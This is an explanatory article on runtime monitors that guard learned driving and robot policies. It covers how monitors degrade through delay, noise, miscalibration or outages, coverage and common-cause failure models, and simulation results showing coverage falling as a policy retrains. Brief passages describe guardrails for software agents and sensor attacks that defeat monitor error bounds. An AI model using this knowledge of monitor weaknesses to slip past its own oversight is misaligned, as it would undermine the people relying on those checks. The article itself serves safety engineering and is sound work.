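# Graceful and abrupt failure of AI systems whose runtime monitors are degraded

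## What a runtime monitor does and what counts as partial failure

A runtime monitor watches a system while it runs and can block an action, raise an alarm or hand control to a simpler, safer fallback. For a car, the fallback may just be braking to a stop. Engineers add monitors to machines whose main controller nobody can prove safe. Today that controller is often a learned policy, which is a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error to choose what a car, drone or robot does next. The field that studies these arrangements is called runtime assurance, and most of its guarantees assume that the monitor works properly.

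A runtime monitor has partly failed when it still runs but works less well. This can happen when a processor runs hot and misses its deadlines, a lens gets dirty, or someone loosens a threshold to stop nuisance alarms. As the monitor gets worse, sometimes the harm it lets through increases gradually, and sometimes safety holds up for a while and then collapses.

### One pass through the loop

Take a car that a learned policy drives along a country road at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A broken-down van blocks the lane ahead. Ten times a second the car goes through the same cycle:

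1. The policy reads the sensors and proposes an action, say "hold this speed and this lane".
2. The monitor estimates the part of the state that matters for safety, here the car's speed and the gap to the van.
3. From these it computes the stopping margin, the room that would remain if the car started braking now.
4. It compares the margin with the trigger threshold, the value at which it intervenes. Let the threshold be 10 metres.
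5. Above the threshold, the policy's action goes through to the steering and pedals. Below it, the fallback brakes.

The stopping margin comes from an example in Borquez and Fisac's *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026). Control engineers write the whole cycle as three functions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) calls them the fallback policy, the monitor and the intervention scheme (the rule for overriding an action that fails the check).

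The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the car is in a state where braking would keep it safe. The monitor allows an action only if braking would still keep the car safe afterward. Otherwise the car brakes, which is safe by assumption. So the car never reaches a state where braking fails. The proof is attractive because it holds whatever the policy proposes, but it requires the monitor to check the action correctly at every step, before the action takes effect.

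Borquez and Fisac note that the filter's safety proof holds only inside its operational design domain, meaning the conditions its designers assumed, such as a dry road or a bound on disturbances. Outside that domain, the filter keeps acting but guarantees nothing. They add that an accident is not inevitable even then, because an imperfect filter may still leave enough margin. An engineer can't use the proof to predict how quickly accidents become more likely once its assumptions fail, because it only establishes whether safety is guaranteed.

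### Switching, correcting and raising an alarm

Designs differ mainly in what happens at step 5.

The Simplex architecture has two complete controllers, a capable but unverified one and a simple verified one, and a decision module that switches between them. In a car, for example, full braking entirely replaces the policy's command when the safety margin runs out. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces the design to Seto and colleagues and to Sha. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it as the basis for handling learned controllers, with the stated purpose of limiting the learned controller's authority without trying to verify it.

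In the traditional version, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over, so one hard stop behind the van would end the trip. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, replaces the policy with a neural network and returns control to it when the system is far enough from the switching boundary, or when a simulation shows no new switch coming soon. While the backup is in control, the network retrains on its mistakes.

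*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed a different restriction, the need to prove the backup controller safe in advance. At each step, its decision module checks a whole plan that begins with the policy's proposed action and ends somewhere permanently safe, such as the side of the road for a car. The module stores the last plan that passed, and the car follows it if the next plan fails. This approach requires much more computation at run time.

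A shield corrects single actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one in advance from a written safety specification and a coarse model of the surroundings. The shield can sit in front of the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or sit behind it and change its chosen action only if that is unsafe. For continuous controls such as speed, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a filter that picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own. With this filter, our car would slow gradually as it neared the van instead of stopping suddenly. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) counts both Simplex and shields as safety filters that replace actions, and distinguishes them from filters that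 project an action onto a nearby safe one.

Researchers also disagree about which design runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues blame switching for chatter, the rapid flipping between two commands, and say gradual correction removes it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, attribute chatter to the filters. In their view, Simplex has a different limit, which is that the backup's certified region restricts how freely the policy can act. Each group probably has particular implementations in mind. Both agree that gradual correction needs more computation while the system runs, and a degraded computer may not finish it in time.

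The remaining option is to raise an alarm and leave the intervention to a person. In the car, the monitor would sound a chime and the driver would have to brake. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) defines a failure detector of this kind for robots. At each moment, it classifies everything observed so far as "ok" or "failure", using a threshold calibrated on runs in which the policy succeeded. Monitors for software agents can both intervene and raise alarms. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) passes, blocks or sends back each proposed tool call, and alerts a person only when the agent has used up its retries.

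A monitor that raises an alarm relies on a person to respond, and people's performance degrades too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the volume of agent activity causes fatigue and a habit of trusting the machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016, after which his F-16 went into a dive. He could not respond when a cockpit voice warned of the altitude and then ordered him to pull up, or when his instructor shouted over the radio. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

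### Where the monitor has to act

The safe set is the set of states in which no harm is occurring. For the car, these are the states in which it is not touching the van. The recoverable set is the smaller set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system inside the safe set. Phan and colleagues define it for a small rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. From speed v with deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so a state is recoverable if that distance is less than the gap to the nearest obstacle. Our car, which can brake at 8 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres.

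A car less than 25 metres from the van is still in a safe state, in the sense that it has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the extreme case of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues use different terms from some other papers. They call the set of all safe states the "constraint set" and use "safe set" only for the states from which the system can still avoid failure.

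A monitor that waits for the system to reach the edge of the safe set triggers at the moment of impact. Looking one step ahead does not help much because, as Mehmood and colleagues note, physical systems have inertia, and the next state may be safe even when it is too late to prevent a collision.

A monitor that checks at intervals must switch before the car reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because at 20 metres per second the car travels two metres between checks. In *SOTER*, a 2019 programming framework for robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, the decision module checks every Δ seconds whether anything the policy might do in the next 2Δ could take the system out of the region that the fallback can hold. If so, it switches to the fallback immediately. Looking only Δ ahead would not be enough, because the fallback needs time to take over. If the system is more than 2Δ from leaving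 the region in the worst case at one check, it is still more than Δ away at the next, which leaves that time. A larger Δ widens the band in which the fallback drives.

Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA reached the same conclusion by formal proof in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. For one drone following another, the formula for the gap at which control must switch includes the sampling interval. They could complete the proof only after they also set an upper limit on that interval.

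So the trigger threshold should be well inside the recoverable set, and the distance from the threshold to the edge of that set is a buffer against delay and error. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares designs by the set of states in which the filter does not override the policy, and a wider buffer has the drawback of shrinking that set.

The recoverable set can also change, because it depends on the fallback as much as on the road. If rain halves the grip, the car needs 50 metres to stop, but a monitor set for dry asphalt waits until 35 metres remain. Losing a sensor can have a similar effect. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) considers fallbacks that must run on whatever measurements remain reliable, and it counts a state as recoverable only if the fallback can maintain it using those measurements. A drone at rest on the ground is in such a state.

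### Slow, noisy, miscalibrated, partly disabled

The natural baseline is a system with no monitor. The policy then causes accidents at its own rate, and there is no unnecessary braking. Each kind of monitor degradation differs from this baseline in a different way.

A slow monitor produces the right output late. If the car's monitor lags by three tenths of a second, braking starts 29 metres from the van instead of 35, which still leaves enough room to stop, but a long enough lag would not. The delay budget is the longest time from hazard to intervention that still lets the fallback succeed. Unlike a missing monitor, a slow one still handles every hazard that leaves it enough time, and braking too late to avoid a collision may still make it less severe.

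A noisy monitor's estimates of the margin scatter around the true value. If an estimate is too large, the monitor misses the van, and if it is too small, the car brakes for nothing. Removing the monitor never causes needless braking.

A miscalibrated monitor makes the same error at every check, for example because its threshold is set at 2 metres when it should be 10, or because its formula assumes the wrong type of road. Checking more often does not average this error away. A threshold that is too lax gives full protection in easy cases and none in tight ones. One that is too strict keeps the car safe but often stops it unnecessarily.

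A partly disabled monitor covers only some hazards or conditions. If the car has lost its radar and its camera works well only in daylight, the monitor is fully effective by day but practically useless at night. Such gaps can be deliberate. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for Auto GCAS forbid it to act during landing, during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. The more hazards fall inside a gap, the more it reduces coverage, which is the fraction of the policy's accidents that the monitor prevents.

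A degraded monitor can be worse than no monitor because it can cause an accident itself. Hobbs and colleagues warn of a navigation failure that could make Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Similarly, a car that brakes hard for a van that isn't there could be hit by a lorry close behind. Removal is also easier to notice than degradation. A driver who knows that the monitor is gone can slow down, but a degraded monitor may look just like a healthy one. Borquez and Fisac observe that a deployed system generally cannot detect when its safety filter's assumptions have stopped holding.

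The four kinds can occur together, and one fault can affect other components as well as the monitor. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a checker's usefulness depends on valid constraints, timing, and failure modes sufficiently independent of the policy's. It cites bit errors from unstable voltage as a risk shared by otherwise isolated components. A fault that makes both the policy and the monitor fail is a common-cause failure. Duplicating a component gives little protection against it, which is why *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

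### When no verdict comes

Sometimes the monitor produces no decision. For example, the car's monitoring computer might hang for half a second while the policy keeps proposing "hold this speed". A fail-open design lets the policy's action go ahead, while a fail-closed design blocks it or brings in the fallback.

Black-Box Simplex fails closed, so if the check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and runs the stored plan. Designers must also choose which controller runs at start-up, before any check has happened. SOTER starts every module under the safe controller, while Neural Simplex starts under the neural network.

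Auto GCAS fails open by design, so it must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues concede that this ranking looks backwards for a collision avoidance system, but report that it was critical to the system's acceptance. The ranking makes sense for an aircraft whose pilot is nearly always awake, but would make much less sense for a car with no driver.

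A system can also apply different rules to actions of different risk. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a governance design for AI systems in which high-risk actions are blocked if a check overruns its time limit, while lower-risk ones may proceed with mandatory logging and escalation. Repeated timeouts put the whole deployment into a degraded mode of restricted operation, as when a car limits its own speed.

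Failing closed is often the safe choice in software, but not always in physical systems. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that a blocked message has no lasting physical effects, while a robot must still manage its position, its contact forces and its distance from people. A car at 20 metres per second cannot do nothing, so failing closed has to mean a particular manoeuvre, and a full stop in a fast lane is itself dangerous.

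Neither rule helps when a monitor is wrong without any sign of a fault. Most noisy and miscalibrated monitors still return a verdict on time, so the system never applies either rule.

### The response curve

A response curve shows how a system fails by plotting harm against the degradation of its monitor. The horizontal axis measures degradation in seconds of delay, the share of hazards missed, or metres of error in the monitor's threshold. The vertical axis measures the accident rate or the severity of the harm. Failure is graceful if a little more degradation always causes only a little more harm, and abrupt if there is a point past which a little more degradation causes much more harm. Nuclear engineers call abrupt failure a cliff edge effect.

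The same car can fail gracefully or abruptly, depending on how its monitor is degraded. If the monitor misses hazards at random, harm grows roughly in proportion to the share missed. If the monitor slows down instead, the car avoids the van until the delay uses up the buffer, after which it hits the van on every such approach at that speed.

The shape of the accident curve depends on which situations it includes. For one approach at one speed, the car either hits the van or doesn't, so the curve is a step. A fleet meets many gaps at many speeds, each with its step in a different place, so the fleet's average curve can look smooth even when accidents rise abruptly on one particular stretch of road.

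Availability, the share of time or tasks in which the system does its job and is not stopped or in fallback, needs its own curve. Mehmood and colleagues remark of their own safety theorem that safety alone is trivial, because a decision module can reject everything. They therefore prove a separate property, transparency, under which a well-behaved policy keeps control. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, address the same concern with three measures: safety gain (the harm that the monitor prevents), residual hazard (the harm that remains) and availability cost. A survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), describes how to obtain such figures in simulation by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor and counting both the misbehaviour avoided and the needless interventions. *Explaining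 Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) both use the three measures, and the latter notes that each added monitor raises the availability cost.

A degraded monitor can reduce either a system's safety or its usefulness while leaving the other almost unchanged. Suppose a self-driving car's monitor times out more and more often. If the car fails closed, it stops at each timeout and completes fewer trips, but the accident rate hardly changes as long as stopping is harmless. If it fails open, it stays on schedule but drives more and more of the time without the monitor's protection. An engineer who measures only accidents in the first case, or only completed trips in the second, will wrongly report that the system copes well.

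The two curves also affect each other through the people in charge. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false fly-up (a pull-up when no collision was imminent) would probably make pilots switch the system off.

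## Predicting the accident rate from the monitor's coverage

The simplest way to predict how many accidents a monitored system will have is to multiply two numbers:

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

The hazard rate is how often the policy gets into a situation that would end in an accident if nothing intervened, and 1 − coverage is the fraction of those accidents that the monitor fails to prevent.

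Suppose the policy in a fleet of cars creates 100 hazards per million km. With a coverage of 0.99, the fleet has one accident per million km. If dirty lenses lower the coverage to 0.95, it has five. Each percentage point of lost coverage adds one accident per million km, so the response curve is a straight line and the failure is graceful. But the failure is not mild, because accidents rise fivefold even though the monitor still handles 95 out of 100 hazards.

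The same four-point loss raises the accident rate by a smaller percentage when coverage is already poor. If coverage falls from 0.50 to 0.46, accidents rise from 50 to 54 per million km, an increase of 8%. A report of a four-point drop is therefore hard to interpret without the starting value.

The formula can also handle a monitor that is off part of the time. If a monitor with a coverage of 0.99 is off for 4% of the distance driven, and hazards are spread evenly, its average coverage is 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.95. But hazards may be more common during outages. If the monitor tends to drop out in heavy rain, that 4% of the distance might contain 20% of the hazards. Average coverage would then be 0.79, and the fleet would have about 21 accidents per million km. This assumes that nobody detects the outages.

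Engineers like the formula because it reduces the testing they need to do. Rushby points out in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* that a failure rate of one in a billion hours, a typical requirement for flight control, would take 114,000 years to demonstrate by testing. Our fleet's target is easier, but to show with 95% confidence that it has at most one accident per million km, the fleet would still have to drive about 3 million km without an accident. Testing the two parts separately takes far less driving. The policy would have to drive about 30,000 km without a hazard, and the monitor would have to handle about 300 simulated hazards, all correctly. If retraining the policy doesn't change the monitor's coverage, only the 30,000 km need repeating.

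### Why coverage depends on the policy

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this saving "illusory" because a monitor's coverage depends on the policy it monitors.

The theory behind their objection appeared earlier, in Popov and Strigini's *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010). The paper studies checkers, simple programs that examine another program's output and raise an alarm if it looks wrong. In its example, the main program calculates sines, and one of the checker's rules is that no answer may exceed 1. If a faulty version of the program sometimes answers 1.3, the checker catches every such error, but it catches none if a different version answers 0.2 where the right answer is 0.8. The checker's coverage is therefore 100% with the first version and zero with the second.

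Popov and Strigini observe that software engineers accept checkers as obviously good practice but have argued for years about N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. They show that with either approach, nobody can work out the reliability of the whole system from the reliability of its parts alone.

For a car, coverage is an average over kinds of hazard, weighted by how often the policy creates each kind. Suppose the monitor prevents 99% of crashes into slow traffic ahead but only half of those in which someone steps out from behind a parked van. An early policy creates 90 traffic hazards and 10 parked-van hazards per million km, which gives 5.9 accidents and an average coverage of 0.94. Training then teaches the policy to keep its distance, so the traffic hazards fall to 20, but the policy also drives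 a little faster past parked vans, and those hazards rise to 14. The policy now creates 66% fewer hazards, but the car has 7.2 accidents per million km, 22% more than before. Coverage has fallen to 0.79 even though the monitor has not changed.

### Five stages of one simulated driver

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. The network handled everything from camera image to steering. The monitor used no machine learning and relied on a different sensor, a simulated lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on an obstacle, and braked if the gap was too short for the speed.

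The researchers built 2,400 scenarios from 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles, or both.

To measure coverage, the researchers first drove every trip without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived, and recorded what the policy did. They then replayed the same trip with the monitor running but unable to brake the car until two seconds before the recorded crash, an interval chosen to suit the car's top speed of 50 km/h. If the car now avoided the crash, they counted a success. They counted any alert before those two seconds as a false alarm. They delayed the braking because a needless stop early in the trip could have kept the car from ever meeting the hazard, and the monitor would have been credited with avoiding a crash by luck.

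The fifth-stage policy was the best driver on its own, and the second-stage policy was the next best. Terrosi and colleagues' results for these two were:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, policy alone (stage 2 → 5) | Coverage (stage 2 → 5) | Crashes per km with monitor (stage 2 → 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
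| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the later policy crashed 26% less than the earlier one without the monitor but 18% more with it. Averaged over all four levels, the later policy with its monitor crashed 0.174 times per km. An engineer who had measured coverage at the second stage and assumed it still held would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

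The fall in coverage is convincing. Each run ends at its first crash, so each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes, but that is enough to tell 0.75 from 0.60. The 18% rise is less certain. With so few crashes, chance could easily move it by ten points, and at the default traffic level the difference between the two policies is no bigger than the rounding. Still, the later policy did worse with the monitor at every traffic level, so chance is a less likely explanation.

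All five policies also came from a single training run. Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that their numbers apply to real cars. Their simulated car was very immature, and even its best version crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres. They say the experiment doesn't establish how common such "nasty surprises" are, but it does show that a safety argument can't rest on the assumption that they are rare. They want the experiment repeated with better-trained policies and several training runs. They also want to know whether using the monitor's alerts to train the policy would make the problem worse. This is plausible, because the policy would learn to avoid exactly the hazards that the monitor can detect.

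The monitor made every version of the policy in this experiment safer, so the results don't support removing it. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the policy and monitor together each time they retrain the policy, which is much more work than testing them separately. Engineers also have to repeat their degradation tests, because a response curve measured with last year's policy may start from the wrong baseline for this year's. A monitor can also lose coverage without any fault that a health check could find. This one lost a fifth of its coverage when the number of vehicles doubled.

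### Bounds that hold for any policy

Engineers can avoid this problem by using the monitor's worst coverage for any kind of hazard instead of its average. The true coverage can't fall below that figure, no matter how retraining changes the mix of hazards. For the car near the parked vans, the worst coverage is 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 17 accidents per million km for the retrained policy, compared with a true rate of 7.2. The bound is pessimistic, and it holds only if the engineers have thought of every kind of hazard.

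*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) develops a more formal version of this idea. Its "generator" is whatever proposes the actions, such as a learned policy. At each step the monitor computes a set of actions it would permit, and it counts as having failed if any action in that set is unsafe, even if the generator never proposes it. The paper assumes that the system's design-time safety case fails with at most some small probability η for any generator in a stated class. If the safety case holds, the system stays safe as long as every action it takes is either viable or comes from a fallback that took over before the monitor's first failure.

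A designer who can establish η doesn't have to remeasure coverage for each new policy in the class. But η is an assumption of the theory, and someone still has to justify it for a real monitor. A lidar monitor that misses 25% of crashes with one policy and 40% with another would not have a useful value of η.

### Why two failure probabilities can't be multiplied

A policy and its monitor can fail together more often than the product of their separate failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain why in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Some emergencies are harder than others, so if the policy has just failed, the emergency is probably a hard one, and the monitor is more likely to fail as well. If each fails in one emergency out of 1,000, it is therefore wrong to conclude that both fail together in only one out of a million.

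The error can be large. Suppose that 1% of emergencies are hard, and that in these the policy and the monitor each fail 10% of the time, independently. In all the others, both always succeed. Each then fails in one emergency out of 1,000, as claimed. But they fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of emergencies, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. The monitor fails in 10% of the emergencies where the policy fails, so its coverage is 0.90, not the 0.999 calculated from its 0.1% failure rate across all emergencies.

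Littlewood and Rushby report that careful experiments have confirmed that programs written independently by separate teams do not fail independently. As a result, though a second program can still be useful, nobody can calculate its benefit from the two failure rates alone.

### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found an exception while thinking about the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. One of them helped assess its reactor shutdown system in the early 1990s. The system has two parts, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary part runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that the code has no faults, so it was allowed to fail in at most one emergency out of 1,000. The secondary part is hard-wired and simple enough that its designers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

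For such a pair, Littlewood and Rushby replace the second failure probability with the probability that the simple part is imperfect. A perfect part will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. The probability of imperfection is the fraction of versions with a critical fault among all those that similar engineers, working in a similar way, might have built for the same job.

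The bound is then:

probability that the system fails in an emergency ≤ p(A) × p(B)

where p(A) is the probability that the complex part fails in an emergency, and p(B) is the probability that the simple part is imperfect. The proof takes a few steps:

1. If the complex part succeeds, the system is safe.
2. If the simple part is perfect, the system is also safe.
3. So the system can fail only if the complex part fails and the simple part is imperfect.
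4. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple part always fails when the complex part does.
5. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that both conditions in step 3 hold.

Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate here because any fault in the simple part was there before the emergency began, so its presence is not evidence that this emergency is hard. A failure of the simple part would be evidence of that.

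Unlike the coverage formula, this bound still works when retraining a learned policy changes the mix of hazards, because a perfect monitor stops every kind. The engineer only needs a new failure probability for the policy. However, few monitors of learned systems could be perfect. Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor was plainly imperfect, so its p(B) is 1 and the bound reduces to the failure probability of the policy alone. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise reserve the bound for special cases in which one part is simple enough to be possibly perfect. A check that a speed is below a limit might be simple enough, provided that the measured speed is right, but recognising a pedestrian is not.

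### The common-cause term

In practice nobody knows p(A) or p(B) exactly, and an assessor's doubts about the two may be connected. If the engineers misunderstood a requirement, for example, both parts may implement the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to put all such shared doubts into a separate probability, C, and to assume that when a common cause is present, the whole system fails. If C is small, the estimate becomes approximately:

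probability of failure ≈ C + P(A) × P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are now the assessor's average estimates with the common causes taken out.

In Rushby's example, statistical testing supports a P(A) of 10⁻³, machine-checked proofs support a P(B) of 10⁻³, and C is 10⁻⁵. The total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and common causes account for ten elevenths of it. Making the monitor ten times better would therefore lower the total by only 8%, to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, while halving C would lower it by 45%.

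Suppose a degraded monitor is out of action in 1% of emergencies, at random. Counting those as monitor failures adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵, to the total, which roughly doubles to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The relative increase is much smaller than the coverage formula gave for dirty lenses, because common causes already dominated the total. But this result depends on the outages being random. If whatever disables the monitor also confuses the policy, as glare might, the extra risk belongs in C, which is not multiplied by 10⁻³. A shared fault in even one emergency out of 10,000 would make the total about ten times larger.

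The estimate of C is also the weakest of the three. An engineer can measure P(A) by testing, but Rushby suggests setting C by considering how the top-level requirements were developed, or by adopting a conventional limit, such as 10⁻⁵, on what anyone may claim. Sensors are an obvious place to look for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in systems that otherwise have two different versions of everything. They cite an Airbus A330 that had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008 because its software, which had no independent backup, filtered spikes out of the angle-of-attack data badly.

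### False interventions need their own term

The discussion so far covers only accidents that the monitor fails to prevent. A monitor can also cause accidents by acting when nothing is wrong, and no coverage value between 0 and 1 accounts for these. Rushby cites a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 as an example of a monitor failing to act. As an example of a monitor acting when it should not have, he cites an American Airlines Airbus A300 whose cockpit displays rebooted in May 1997 while the crew were recovering from a spin.

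The two failures need separate terms partly because they have different units. A missed hazard happens at a particular moment, so engineers count misses per hazard. A false intervention can happen at any time during normal operation, so they count it per hour or per kilometre. Rushby therefore converts both to risk per unit of time. Leaving out the common-cause terms, his bound for a monitored system has the form:

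risk ≤ c₁ × F(A) × P(B₁) + c₂ × F(B₂) × P(B₂)

The first half covers missed hazards. F(A) is how often the policy fails, and P(B₁) is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss something. The second half covers false interventions. P(B₂) is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it act without cause, and F(B₂) is how often a monitor with that fault would do so. The weights c₁ and c₂ reflect how bad each outcome is. The policy's failure rate does not appear in the second half, so a better policy does not reduce false interventions.

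The coverage formula also needs a term for accidents caused by false alarms. If our fleet's monitor brakes unnecessarily once per 1,000 km, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end collision, these stops add one accident per million km, as many as the monitor misses at a coverage of 0.99. The false alarm rate at which a monitor stops being worth having depends on the chance that an unnecessary stop causes a collision, the monitor's coverage, and how dangerous the policy is without the monitor.

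Terrosi and colleagues left such accidents out of their simulation, so their monitor could only help. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps in which the car was safe. The simulator ran ten steps a second, so a 1% rate means an average of one false alarm every ten seconds of safe driving. With more vehicles on the road, the rate doubled between the first and fifth stages of training. The researchers suggest that a better policy might make this problem worse by learning bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard.

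### What to record before degrading anything

To find out what degradation does, an engineer first needs figures for the healthy monitor. The three measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues proposed suit this purpose because they separate the harm from the cost. To calculate them, the engineer gives each moment of a run a safety score and a mission score, then adds up each score over the rest of the run. Averaged over the conditions the system will meet, the measures are:

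- safety gain: the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it
- residual hazard: the safety score with error-free perception minus the score with the monitor
- availability cost: the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard from the unmonitored system. If the score simply counts accidents, coverage is the safety gain divided by that total. Unlike coverage in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, the safety gain can be negative, so it can show when a monitor causes more accidents than it prevents.

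A monitor's measured benefit depends heavily on how it is scored. Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car with a neural network that detects pedestrians and an emergency brake. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and in most runs the researchers corrupted the camera image with faults such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared from nowhere. Scored on how many of the network's errors it caught, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. By this measure, it seemed to remove three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability.

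When they scored the same monitor on accidents, the safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075, and the availability cost was 0.800. Without the monitor, the car would have hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs. The monitor prevented half of those collisions and cut the time the car spent driving by 80%. Both figures are uncertain, because 15% of 53 runs is only eight collisions, and each run ended at the first stop, so a car that could set off again after a false alarm would have lost less time. Even so, the two ways of scoring gave very different results, because most of the errors that the monitor caught would never have hurt anyone.

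In a test with drones that had to find an emergency landing site, scoring the monitor by its errors again overstated its benefit. When the researchers counted the dangerous landing sites it rejected, its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard was 0.195. When they compared the sites where the drone would actually have landed, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. The monitor sometimes rejected the only good site, and the drone then had to open its parachute wherever it was.

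Guerin and colleagues stress that the measures are valid only for a specific model in specific conditions, which agrees with what Terrosi and colleagues found. An engineer should therefore record all three measures for the current policy and break them down by type of hazard. Otherwise, if coverage falls in a later test, the engineer won't be able to tell whether the monitor got worse or the hazards changed.

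### Adding measured error rates and delays

Coverage combines everything that can go wrong with a monitor into one number, while a more detailed model would separate the causes. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes one such model, which Kaczmarek published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026. It treats the monitor as an unreliable sensor with three measured properties: how often it misses a hazard, how often it raises a false alarm, and how its detection delays are distributed. These properties give an upper bound on the probability of failure over a limited period.

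A rough calculation with similar measurements shows why the model should include delays. Suppose our fleet's monitor misses 1% of hazards, and 4% of its detections come too late for the brakes to help. Its coverage is then 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95. A car that drives 100,000 km meets about ten hazards, so its chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a monitor that missed just as many hazards but was never late, the chance would be about 10%, yet a test that counted only missed detections would give the two monitors the same score.

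These models work only if the monitor makes errors at a stable rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* points out that an attacker who controls some of the sensors can choose when the errors happen, so there is no stable rate to measure and calculate a bound from.

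## How much delay a monitor can afford

A monitor can detect every hazard and still prevent no accidents if it always acts too late. For a car braking in a straight line, the delay budget is the longest delay that still leaves room to stop, and an engineer can calculate it from the car's speed, how hard it can brake and the gap ahead.

### Where the time goes

Take the car driving at 20 metres per second again, and suppose that the broken-down van comes into view around a bend. Several things have to happen before the car starts to slow down. The times in this table are invented worst cases:

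| Stage | What takes the time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera takes 20 pictures a second, and the van may appear just after one of them | 50 ms |
| Computing | Software finds the van in the picture and estimates the gap | 100 ms |
| Deciding | The monitor checks ten times a second and acts only after two bad results in a row | 200 ms |
| Switching | The computer replaces the policy's command with the fallback's | 50 ms |
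| Actuation | Pressure builds up in the brakes | 200 ms |

The total delay is 600 ms. Computing takes only a sixth of that, so an engineer who times just the software will badly underestimate it.

The deciding stage is easy to overlook because much of it is a design choice. Waiting for a second bad result prevents some false alarms but adds a full checking interval to the delay. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language models, counting a response as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe predictions. If a remote person makes the decision, this stage also includes the person's response time and the time the network takes to carry the question and the answer. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the sum of these as the decision latency of a remotely assisted car.

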